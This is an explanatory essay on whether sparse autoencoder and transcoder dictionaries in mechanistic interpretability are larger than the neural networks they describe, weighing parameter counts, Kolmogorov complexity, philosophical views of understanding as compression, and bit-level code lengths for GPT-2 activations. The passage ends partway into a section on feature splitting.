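# Feature-level explanations that are larger than the neural network they explain

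## How a list of features comes to outgrow the network

A feature-level explanation of a neural network lists the properties that the network represents internally, often with an account of how it computes some of them from others. Such explanations belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers usually obtain the list by training a second network, most often a sparse autoencoder, on the internal activity of the first. The second network is often bigger. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, while a set of commonly sized sparse autoencoders for it has about 461 million. It is not obvious in what sense, if any, these explanations are simpler than the networks they explain, as most people expect explanations to be.

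### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Between layers, it holds one list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. The vector's length, d, is the width of the layer. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and its d is 768. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, adds the outputs of an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to the vector. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP, whose units are called neurons, transforms each token's vector on its own. The running total is called the residual stream.

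Neurons in language models rarely seem to stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations, where a direction can be any fixed combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ and the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. The features can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from feature strengths to activation vector has to be linear.

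Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively used one of them, that features are the properties to which a sufficiently large model would dedicate neurons. The problem of explanations outgrowing the network begins with this definition, because it describes the contents of a network by reference to a larger one.

### How features share dimensions

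A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than d features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted pickup is called interference.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are active at once, when h is 0 and so both readouts are 0. With p at 1 per cent, that happens on one input in ten thousand,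 and each readout accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of its feature. A linear readout never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p, while storing both in h gives 2p². Storing both therefore gives a smaller error whenever p is below one half, and at 1 per cent the error is fifty times smaller.

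Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements through training alone. Their toy model takes a vector x of synthetic features. Each feature is zero with a set probability (its sparsity) and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and has an importance, which sets how heavily errors on it are weighted. The model compresses x into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). One experiment used twenty features and five dimensions. Without the ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense. As they became sparser, it began to store more than five, at first as opposed pairs like the one above and later in other geometric arrangements. A negative bias b lets the model discard small amounts of interference.

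These are tiny networks trained on invented data, and the authors say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. The evidence from trained language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the sum of three neurons singled out one compound word almost perfectly, although single neurons of this kind also respond to unrelated phrases. This is consistent with superposition, but it does not show that the model has more features than neurons.

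### The larger network that a dictionary writes out

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from their toy models that trained networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". The larger network would have one neuron per feature and no interference between features, and nearly all of its neurons would be inactive on any given input. The trained network would approximate it with fewer neurons. The toy models could also learn to compute absolute values on features in superposition, which gives some support for extending the hypothesis from storing features to computing with them.

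A dictionary is the full list of directions that a method uses to describe a network's activations, and it is an attempt to write out the larger network. If the hypothesis is right, a good dictionary must have more entries than the layer has dimensions, so having more entries is not suspicious in itself.

The weights come from what it costs to make such a list explicit. Shi and colleagues review results on how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read off every feature to a fixed accuracy when at most k are active at once. The required width grows roughly with k², but only with the logarithm of the number of features. So a modest width can hold a huge number of them. The table of readout directions gets no such discount. It takes one number per dimension per feature, so it grows in direct proportion to the number of features. A network that merely uses its features has no need to store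 that table. (How many features it can also compute with is a separate matter, with much tighter limits.)

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with a single wide hidden layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form, in which x is an activation vector of width d:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder W_enc turns the d numbers of x into D numbers, where D is much larger than d. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder W_dec rebuilds x by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. Training penalises both reconstruction error and activity in the hidden layer. The average number of active units per token, written L0, is commonly between ten and a few hundred. McDougall and colleagues call the D hidden units latents, to distinguish them from the features that the language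 model is supposed to have. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. The distinction matters for questions of size because researchers choose D before training, but nobody knows how many features the model has.

Bricken and colleagues used SAEs instead of more elaborate ways of finding sparse combinations because an algorithm that is too strong might find features that the model itself cannot access. Exact recovery of a sparse vector from a compressed one is NP-hard, so a language model is certainly not doing it. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should be roughly as powerful. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The largest SAE has about 134 million weights (2 × 512 × 131,072), all to describe the activity of 512 neurons. Most of their analysis used an SAE with 4,096 latents, which has about 4 million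 weights.

A transcoder is a close relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE describes the activations at a layer. Like an SAE, it uses a few active latents out of many. It can therefore replace the MLP, and its latents are easier to link into circuits, which are sets of features together with the connections by which some are computed from others. This is because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is the product of the first latent's activation, which depends on the input, and a fixed number that can be read off the weights. With an SAE, the path runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, and both factors change with the input. A transcoder is also the most literal version of the imagined larger network, since it is itself a wider, sparser MLP.

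### Counting the weights

The parameter counts that follow are arithmetic from the shapes of the matrices, with the small bias terms left out.

A standard transformer layer has four d × d attention matrices and an MLP that expands the vector from d to 4d dimensions and back, for a total of 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights. An SAE with D latents has an encoder and a decoder of dD weights each, or 2dD in total, so it is larger than the layer once D exceeds 6d. A transcoder of the same shape replaces only the MLP, which it outgrows once D exceeds 4d, the MLP's neuron count.

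For GPT-2 small, 6d is 4,608. A dictionary of 25,000 latents, about 33 for each dimension, is well past it.

| | One layer | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, without embeddings | 7.1 million | 85 million |
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 38.4 million | 461 million |
| The same SAE with tied weights | 19.2 million | 230 million |

With the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, still little more than a quarter of the number in the twelve SAEs. In the last row of the table, the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, a design that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in an early paper on SAEs, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They chose it partly because it halves the memory needed, and saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP activations. Tying the weights this way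 raises the break-even point from 6d to 12d, but at 25,000 latents the SAEs still have more weights than the network.

The comparison is also rough because an SAE on the residual stream describes a vector rather than reproducing the layer's computation, and because weights are not the same as bits. The number of bits per token that a dictionary saves has to be measured separately.

### How large published dictionaries are

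The best-known large dictionaries date from 2024, when Anthropic trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, report sizes of up to 34 million latents (features, in their usage). Anthropic has not published the model's width, so any ratio depends on a guess. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the width of GPT-3, about 12,000, which would give 2,833 latents per dimension, but suggests that a width nearer 8,200 is more likely. With either width, the largest dictionary would have more than 550 billion weights, between 470 and 700 times as many as a standard layer of that width. Many of these weights are wasted on latents that never fire. Shi and colleagues put the number of live latents at roughly 12 million, and counting only those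 would cut the number of weights to about a third. They also cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, where better training kept the share of dead latents to 7 per cent.

In 2025 the largest dictionaries began to span layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A latent in the first layer therefore has 18 decoder directions, and a latent in the last has one. If the latents are spread evenly over the layers, each has an average of 9.5 decoder directions plus one encoder direction, so the transcoder's 10 million latents have about 105 million directions in all. It has more parameters than the MLPs it replaces unless the model's layers are more than 700,000 wide,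 around sixty times the width of GPT-3. The replacement is still incomplete. According to figures collected by Shi and colleagues, 39 per cent of the influence from input to output in the resulting graphs, weighted by strength, passes through terms that stand for the transcoder's errors.

The largest total comes from a release for Google's five open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and add up to about 44 billion. Producing the release meant training over 1 trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

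Those two numbers shouldn't be compared directly, because nobody would use the whole release to explain anything. According to McDougall and colleagues, at each of four chosen layers in every model, the residual stream alone has SAEs in four widths, from 16,000 to 1 million latents, and three levels of sparsity, which makes twelve alternative descriptions of the same vectors. Other SAEs cover the attention and MLP outputs. The transcoders come both with and without an extra linear path from input to output, some dictionaries come in several random seeds, and everything has a second version for the chat-tuned model. An explanation would use one dictionary per layer, and whether it is larger than the network depends on which ones are chosen. For a layer 5,000 wide, with about 300 million weights, the dictionary with 16,000 latents has about 160 million parameters and is smaller than the layer,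 while the one with 256,000 latents has about 2.6 billion. Multi-layer dictionaries grow faster still, since their parameter count rises with the square of the number of layers.

Adding up latents across a suite is misleading in the same way. The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, had more than 30 million latents, but as Shi and colleagues point out, its makers warned that many probably overlap and that the total is not a count of features.

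A dictionary can be smaller than the layer it describes or hundreds of times larger, depending largely on a number that somebody picked, so we can conclude little from the weight count alone. Does a dictionary compress the network's weights, its activations, or its behaviour on some body of text, if it compresses anything? If superposition is real and the network computes with more features than it has neurons, how large would an explanation have to be? And what should we count on each side to compare their sizes fairly?

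## What size means, and whether an explanation has to be short

Counting weights is only one way to measure the size of an explanation. People who argue about size use at least five measures, often without saying which, and which of two objects is larger can depend on the measure.

### Five measures of size

An object's size can be measured in at least five ways. The parameter count is the number of separate numbers that specify the object. Its storage size in bits also depends on the precision and format of those numbers. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, regardless of how long the program runs. A fourth measure is the number of parts active on one input, which for a dictionary is L0. The fifth is the number of words a person must read to learn what the object is or does.

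A network might contain a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard. The network multiplies every input by the whole matrix. It might also contain a list of 50,000 random 32-bit numbers and look up one of them for each input.

| | Chessboard matrix | Random list | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | Matrix |
| Bits of storage | 1,000,000 | 1,600,000 | List |
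| Shortest program | One line of code | About 1,600,000 bits | List |
| Parts active on one input | 1,000,000 | 1 | Matrix |
| Words for the whole object | One sentence | 50,000 numbers | List |

Like the list, a dictionary has many parts and uses few of them at a time. With 25,000 latents and an L0 of 100, it uses 0.4 per cent of its latents on a typical token, although the encoder has to compute all 25,000 to determine which.

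Dictionaries with more parameters than the network can still be shorter to read if we count the words in their labels. Suppose somebody wrote a ten-word label for every latent in the twelve GPT-2 small dictionaries described earlier. The 300,000 labels would total 3 million words, while the network has 124 million parameters, so the labels would take about a fortieth of the reading. This assumes that a label is a fair substitute for a direction, which is a lot to assume. For a single token, with 100 latents active in each layer, the reader would need 1,200 labels, or 12,000 words.

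Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, similarly distinguish three measures of simplicity: parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits; conciseness, its description length in bits; and Kolmogorov complexity. L0 measures parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that when measuring parsimony, it isn't always clear what counts as an entity, and a very complex entity counts the same as a very simple one.

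### The shortest program

Fix a general-purpose programming language U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

which is the length of the shortest program p that prints x and stops. The choice of language makes little difference for long strings. A translator from one language to another has some fixed length, so switching languages changes K by at most that length, whatever x is.

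Most strings have no short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. There is also no general procedure for finding K. As Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) explain, one would have to run every program that might do better than the best one so far. Some of these never halt, and there is no general way to distinguish them from programs that halt after a very long time. Any compression tool therefore gives only an upper bound on K, and that bound can be far too high. For example, Wolfram Science shows a picture that has a very short generating rule, even though it has almost no visible regularity and standard statistical methods find none.

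Kolmogorov complexity makes large dictionaries look surprisingly small. Somebody who has the network, the training text and the random seed can rebuild a dictionary by running its training script again, if the hardware gives repeatable results. It follows that, up to a constant,

K(dictionary) ≤ K(network, text, seed) + length of the training script

Doubling the number of latents changes one number in the script. Once the network and the text are given, almost anything that a short program computes from the network is very small by this measure, whether or not it explains anything. The measure therefore can't be used to distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. The text is a large item on the right-hand side, and whether it belongs there is a separate question.

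### Mathematical and semantic descriptions

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who co-authored one of the early SAE papers, distinguishes two kinds of description that are both called "explanations". A mathematical description breaks the network into unlabelled objects, such as neurons, directions or parts of the weights, and gives the connections between them. A semantic description gives the meaning of these objects. Each has its own accuracy and length. Sharkey measures the length of a mathematical description in objects and that of a semantic description in words or concepts.

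A list of a network's weights is a perfectly accurate mathematical description of the network, but it is very long and isn't a semantic description. A list of its polytopes, the regions of input space within which a ReLU network acts as a single linear map, would be even longer, because a network has exponentially more polytopes than neurons. Polytopes follow the network's nonlinear structure more closely than directions do, but the list would be too long for anyone to read.

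Moving from neurons to latents can lengthen one description while shortening the other. A neuron that responds to four unrelated kinds of text, like the one described earlier, needs a four-part label, while a latent that responds to only one of them needs a single part. But a dictionary has more latents than the layer has neurons, so the total number of words may rise or fall. Sharkey acknowledges that there is no formal reason to expect sparse latents to have short semantic descriptions. The expectation rests on the approach seeming to work and on a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features.

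He came to prefer the word "description" during a debate about whether SAEs shorten anything. He had written about explaining a network on a dataset, but later replaced the word because an explanation implies understanding, which requires both kinds of description. In this usage, an SAE without labels is a mathematical description but not yet an explanation. The weight counts that make dictionaries look so large measure only the mathematical part.

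### The argument that an explanation must be shorter

If length didn't matter, interpretability research would be unnecessary, because a complete account of any network's behaviour is already available. For any input x, we can record every step of the computation that takes it to the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation. It even amounts to a formal proof that the network maps x to y, but hardly anyone would say that it helps them understand the network. The obvious reason is that the record doesn't compress the computation.

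In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used compression to define when a pattern exists. The website Geometry Matters summarises his criterion: a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anybody can devise it". The last clause matters because there is no general way to compute the shortest description.

According to reading notes from IIT Kanpur, Dennett's example is a set of images with 900 positions each. A program prints alternating blocks of dots and blanks and adds between 1 and 50 per cent noise. One can send an image dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or describe the blocks and list the exceptions. With an ideal code, the list of exceptions takes about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 422 at 10 per cent, 730 at 25 per cent and 823 at 33 per cent. At 50 per cent it takes all 900, so describing the blocks saves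 nothing. Patterns therefore come in degrees, and the block pattern is still faintly present when a third of the dots are wrong. Dennett calls an image random if it can't be compressed, following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness.

The answer also depends on what the description has to reproduce. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's essays, points out that randomness is easy to compress if the aim is to reproduce a process's statistics rather than one particular output. Recording a particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses takes about a thousand bits, but tossing a coin is enough to model the process.

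*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) develops the step from patterns to understanding most fully. Wilkenfeld, a philosopher of science, contrasts himself with students who have memorised a derivation of De Morgan's laws, about 20 or 30 steps long, for a logic exam. He instead remembers some basic facts, rules and heuristics from which he can rebuild the derivation, and he proposes that understanding consists in being in this state. A fellow student of his once memorised a whole soundness proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

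By Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a smaller description length. Description length, a notion he takes from statistics, is the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of the data when described with the help of that hypothesis. Short descriptions save memory. They also avoid overfitting, because a rule that reproduces every data point exactly also reproduces the noise and so predicts badly.

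This leads to an odd result, which he accepts. Suppose a tenth-degree curve fits 22 noisy points well, while a quadratic needs a separate list of 22 errors. The tenth-degree curve then gives more understanding of those 22 points alone, though the quadratic is better for understanding how they fit into the wider world.

Other philosophers put structure before brevity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objects of understanding seem more structured and interconnected than the objects of knowledge, which can be isolated facts. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) combines structure and brevity by modeling the content of understanding as a graph that can be compressed. On a view like this, a list of latents isn't enough for understanding, however short it is, because it leaves out the connections between them.

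### Four hard cases

De Morgan's laws fit on one line, and their derivation takes 20 or 30. We'd normally say the derivation explains why the laws hold. But in Kolmogorov's sense it contains almost no information beyond the statement, because a short program can search all possible proofs in order of length and print the first one that works. For a difficult theorem, that search could outlast the universe. The written derivation saves the reader the search and lets them check each step.

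An unzipped archive is similar. The archive and its contents determine each other, so their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most a small constant, but the archive takes far fewer bits to store. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the zip file as a counterexample to simply equating explanation with compression, since it isn't obvious that the zipped version gives anyone more understanding than the original. They conclude that explanations are compressions that help people understand. The unzipped file takes more storage, but someone can find and read one paragraph without decoding everything else.

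Commented source code is different because it contains information that the binary lacks. A compiler can produce the binary from the source, but nobody can reliably recover the comments and original names from the binary. They record what the programmer was trying to do, which isn't needed to run the program. The source may be longer than the binary by every measure of the whole, including Kolmogorov complexity, and still be much more useful for repairing the program, since someone fixing a bug reads one function rather than all of the source.

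In Jorge Luis Borges's short story *On Exactitude in Science*, an empire's cartographers make a map that matches the empire point for point and is just as large, and later generations abandon it as useless. The map's size is wasted because it keeps all the detail of the territory in the same arrangement, so finding a town on the map takes as much walking as finding the town itself. The straightforward explanation of a network also keeps all the detail in the same arrangement, so finding something in it is no easier than finding it in the network.

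The compression view handles the map easily. For the proof and the archive, Wilkenfeld's theory has an answer that doesn't look ad hoc. In his theory, the thing a person holds in mind has to be short, and compression counts only if a person can undo it. He says explicitly that remembering a quick rule for some repeated symbols in a proof, and learning the rest by brute force, wouldn't aid understanding. He also allows people to keep expanded and compressed versions side by side, as most of us do with the multiplication table and the method for working it out.

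The drawback of this answer is that the theory no longer limits how long a written explanation can be. A long textbook may be the best way to give a reader a short set of principles. The theory would require a dictionary to be smaller than the network it explains only if the reader had to keep the dictionary in their head, and nobody keeps 25,000 directions in their head.

Source code is harder to accommodate. A defender can say that the comments explain both the binary and its purpose, and that the two together are longer than the source. That may well be right, but anyone can make an explanation look short by enlarging what it is supposed to explain. The argument is therefore useful only if the defender specifies what is being explained before measuring it.

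The shortest description may also be a wrong explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the network's own. A very short program could compress the network's behaviour very well by reproducing its outputs with a completely different method, and so be wrong about how the network produces them.

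### Conciseness as one virtue among several

*Evaluating Explanations* judges explanations by several criteria instead of a single test. In its framework, a mechanistic explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain and make claims that could turn out false. The paper then compares valid explanations by virtues drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data given the explanation. Fruitfulness is the same probability for data that were not available when someone devised the explanation. A unifying explanation connects observations rather than only predicting each one separately, and a nomological one appeals to general laws. The paper ranks simplicity among the three most important virtues, with fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

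An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity. Formally, it must be at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc is accuracy and k is some measure of complexity.

The step-by-step record of a network's computation scores well on accuracy, precision and falsifiability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mark it down for its length, but also because it treats every input separately, predicts nothing new, and would work about as well if one of the weights changed slightly. So one can reject it without believing that every long explanation is bad.

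A description larger than the network can have several of the virtues. It can be more accurate than a short one, and more open to refutation, since it includes a separate claim about what removing each latent will do. It can also have local decodability, a virtue that Ayonrinde and Jaburi add in an appendix, which means that a reader can retrieve one part of the explanation without going through the rest. The unzipped archive, the source code and a dictionary with an entry for each latent all have it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that local decodability trades off against conciseness, and that the exact limit is unknown. The right balance depends on the purpose. Someone who needs guarantees about a model needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude intervention, and so may have to accept a longer explanation.

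A larger explanation does not necessarily unify what it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see it as an advantage that a single dictionary serves for all the activations at a layer, but they also wonder whether cataloguing a model's features is much different from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

Big dictionaries are most open to the criticism that they are easy to vary. Some latents have little effect on the network's output, so their activations are close to free parameters, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the habit of widening dictionaries without clear justification as a sign of ad hoc explanation. Their formula's penalty for this depends on k, which they leave open, and they say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an unsolved problem. If k is Kolmogorov complexity, widening the dictionary adds almost nothing to k,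 because only one number in the training script changes. If k is the length of the full written-out dictionary, each new latent on GPT-2 small's residual stream adds 1,536 weights, and it has to improve the fit to the data by more than the bits those weights take up.

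## Whether a dictionary compresses the network's activations

A dictionary's size might be justified if it lets us describe the network's activations in fewer bits. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring this by treating an SAE as a code for sending activations to another person.

### A message in two parts

A sender has the activation vectors that a network produced on some text, and a receiver wants to rebuild them to within an agreed error. The sender runs the SAE's encoder and transmits, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. The sender also transmits the decoder, which the receiver uses to rebuild the vectors. The encoder stays with the sender. Statisticians call this a two-part code:

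total bits = bits for the decoder + number of tokens × bits per token

The error limit can apply to the rebuilt activations or to the network's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the SAE with the shortest message among those that stay within the limit. They don't count the decoder in the message length, because the sender transmits it only once and it adds fewer bits per token as the text grows.

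If L0 latents are active out of D, and the strength of each takes B bits, then

bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where log₂ D is the number of bits it takes to pick one latent out of D. A wider dictionary usually reaches the same error with fewer active latents, but each of them costs more to identify. The shortest message therefore tends to lie at some intermediate width. Minimising L0 alone has no such stopping point, since it favours ever wider dictionaries until each activation vector has a latent of its own.

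### Reading latents one at a time

A short code can be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that they call independent additivity. The explanation of a set of active latents should be roughly the sum of the explanations of its members:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

For activations, the sum is ordinary vector addition. For English labels, it is closer to stringing adjectives together. The requirement is needed because a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could check whether each pair means something that its two members don't.

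An SAE's decoder meets the requirement that each number be understandable separately, because it only adds directions. A more powerful nonlinear decoder might well allow a shorter message, but the effect of each number would then depend on all the others.

Independent additivity also gives a more exact way to count bits than the bound does. The message length is the sum of the lengths for the separate latents, and the ideal length for each is its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the values it can take. Just recording whether a latent is on takes one bit per token if it is on for half of all tokens, but 0.026 bits if it is on for 0.26 per cent of them. A list of 25,000 numbers can therefore take fewer bits to send than a list of 768 if nearly all of the 25,000 are zero.

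### The figures for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to an openly available SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They allow 7 bits per strength, which is 8-bit precision without the sign, since the strengths are never negative. Picking one latent out of 25,000 takes 14.6 bits, so the SAE needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the raw activations at the same precision takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. (Raw activations can be negative, so 8 bits each would be more accurate, which makes 6,144.)

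The 1,405 bits are an upper bound that allows 950 bits for recording which latents are active. If all the latents were active equally often, their entropies would add up to 652 bits instead, and the total would be about 1,107. Real latents differ in how often they are active, which lowers the total further.

For comparison, *Interpretability as Compression* also considers a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. L0 is then 1, and D is 50,257 (the size of GPT-2's vocabulary) to the power of 128, so log₂ D is about 1,999. The paper gives the total as 13,993 bits per token, which is 7 × 1,999, but its formula adds the 7 bits, which gives 2,006. A reader raised the discrepancy in the comments on the paper's forum version. A co-author confirmed that they had multiplied by 7, and pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE's 1,405.

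With the correction, the one-latent code is less than half as long as the raw activations, whereas the published figure put it at more than twice their length. The SAE's code is still the shortest of the three, but the example no longer shows that extreme sparsity is worse than no sparsity.

### Charging for the dictionary and for lost accuracy

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the size of the decoder, which has 768 × 25,000 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each. The SAE saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits per token, so it makes up for the decoder after about 34,000 tokens, or about 77,000 if each decoder number takes 16 bits. They were therefore justified in ignoring the decoder for any corpus of the size that people use to train SAEs, as long as the alternative is to send raw activations at 7 bits per number.

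Comparing the SAE with that alternative favours the SAE, which captures only 93 per cent of the variance of the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, but the effect may be large. If the sender of raw activations could also lose 7 per cent of the variance, a standard result in information theory implies that each normally distributed number would need ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits, so 768 of them would need about 1,473 bits. With the same total variance, activations that are not normally distributed, or that vary more in some directions than in others, would need fewer bits with an ideal code, although a practical code would need somewhat more than an ideal one.

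So most of the drop from 5,376 bits to 1,405 could come from allowing inaccuracy, and the published figures aren't enough to tell whether the SAE is shorter than a dense code of equal accuracy. One could instead keep the SAE and also send what it misses, but then one must decide how to count the bits needed for that.

### Sending the text instead

A more serious problem for the SAE is that the one-latent code can be made much shorter. That code identifies the whole 128-token sequence again at every token. But an activation in GPT-2 depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so the sender could identify just those. That would take about 1,007 bits on average, fewer than the SAE's 1,405. The sender could do better by transmitting each token only once. A token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits, and a receiver who has the network can run it on the text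 to recompute every activation exactly.

Even 15.6 bits per token is more than necessary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that arithmetic coding, which gives more likely sequences shorter codes, can compress text to about the language model's cross-entropy on it. If the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 30 equally likely tokens, the text would need about 4.9 bits per token.

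A receiver who already has the network should therefore always prefer the text. If the receiver doesn't have it, the sender must transmit the weights as well:

| What the sender transmits | Bits per token | Bits sent once |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 5,376 | None |
| SAE code and decoder | 1,405 | 134 million |
| Text and GPT-2 small | 15.6 | 1,984 million |

The bottom row assumes 124 million weights at 16 bits each, a fixed-length code for the tokens, and a receiver whose computer reproduces the network's arithmetic exactly. The break-even point, which is also just arithmetic, comes at the number of tokens n for which

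1,984 million + 15.6n = 134 million + 1,405n

This gives an n of roughly 1.3 million tokens. Beyond that, the network and the text together are shorter than the SAE's message, and they reproduce the activations without loss. Different assumptions change this crossover point but not the outcome. With 7 bits per weight, the same precision as the dictionary, it falls to about 530,000 tokens. If the receiver gets only the embeddings and the first eight layers, at 16 bits per weight, it is about 1 million. The SAE also covers just one layer, whereas the full network and the text give the activations of all twelve. Twelve SAEs with the same width and L0 would stop being shorter after about 22,000 tokens.

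A natural reply is that a code explains nothing if the receiver has to run the network to decode it. The weights and the text give the receiver only the step-by-step record of the computation described earlier. This code also fails independent additivity, because each token's contribution to an activation depends on the tokens before it.

This is a good reason to want a dictionary. But it implies that the shortest code is not the explanation, and that the restriction on the decoder, rather than the number of bits, rules out the text. The GPT-2 figures can support the narrower claim that an SAE gives a short code for a receiver that can only add up fixed directions.

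In other cases too, the length of a code depends on what the receiver can compute. De Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, split a language model between two devices and compressed the activations sent from one to the other. With the GPT-2 small architecture split after the third layer, their neural codec reduced the activations from 12,288 bits per token to 150, and the model's predictions were on average as good as before. The 150 bits are about a tenth of the SAE's bound, though the code has no parts that anyone could label. The comparison is loose because the layer is different, the 150 bits leave out the codec's own weights, and training for a short code may have made the activations themselves easier to compress.

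The same study found that later layers took more bits than earlier ones for equally good predictions. In principle this shouldn't happen, because processing can't add information about the input (the data processing inequality). De Andrade and colleagues attribute it partly to the limits of their codecs. They use V-entropy, the shortest average code length available to a restricted family V of probability models. Ordinary entropy is the special case in which V contains every possible model. An SAE whose latents must be coded separately can be thought of as another restricted family, which researchers chose because people can read its output.

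### Strokes of handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested whether choosing the shortest code yields sensible latents. They trained SAEs of various widths and sparsities on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and compared only those with a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. They rounded the strengths of the active latents to roughly 5 bits, which changed the error by about 0.0001, and added up the entropies of the latents.

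In narrow SAEs with a high L0, code length grew in proportion to L0 because most of the bits encoded how strongly the latents were active. The latents looked like small fragments of digits or, at the densest settings, like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis gives. In very wide SAEs with a low L0, most of the bits identified which latents were active, and the latents resembled whole digits from the training images. The shortest code came from between these extremes, where the latents looked like pen strokes that were long enough to recognise but could be used in several digits.

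The result fits the idea that a good description is made of reusable parts. An SAE that memorises whole digits can be very sparse, but it doesn't break them into parts. The evidence is limited because Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by looking at them and trained the SAEs on images rather than on a network's activations.

Their assumption that the dataset is large enough to ignore the decoder is also less safe here. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 5 bits per number, the decoder adds about 65 bits per image for every thousand latents, if the message includes each training image once. Counting these bits would move the minimum towards narrower SAEs, by an amount that depends on how steeply the code length rises on either side.

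### When splitting a latent saves bits

Wider dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Some splitting is useful, as when separate latents for quantifiers and category theory replace one for mathematical terminology. Ayonrinde and colleagues contrast this with an SAE that had dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. They use a model with two yes-or-no variables, A and B, to work out when splitting shortens the code.

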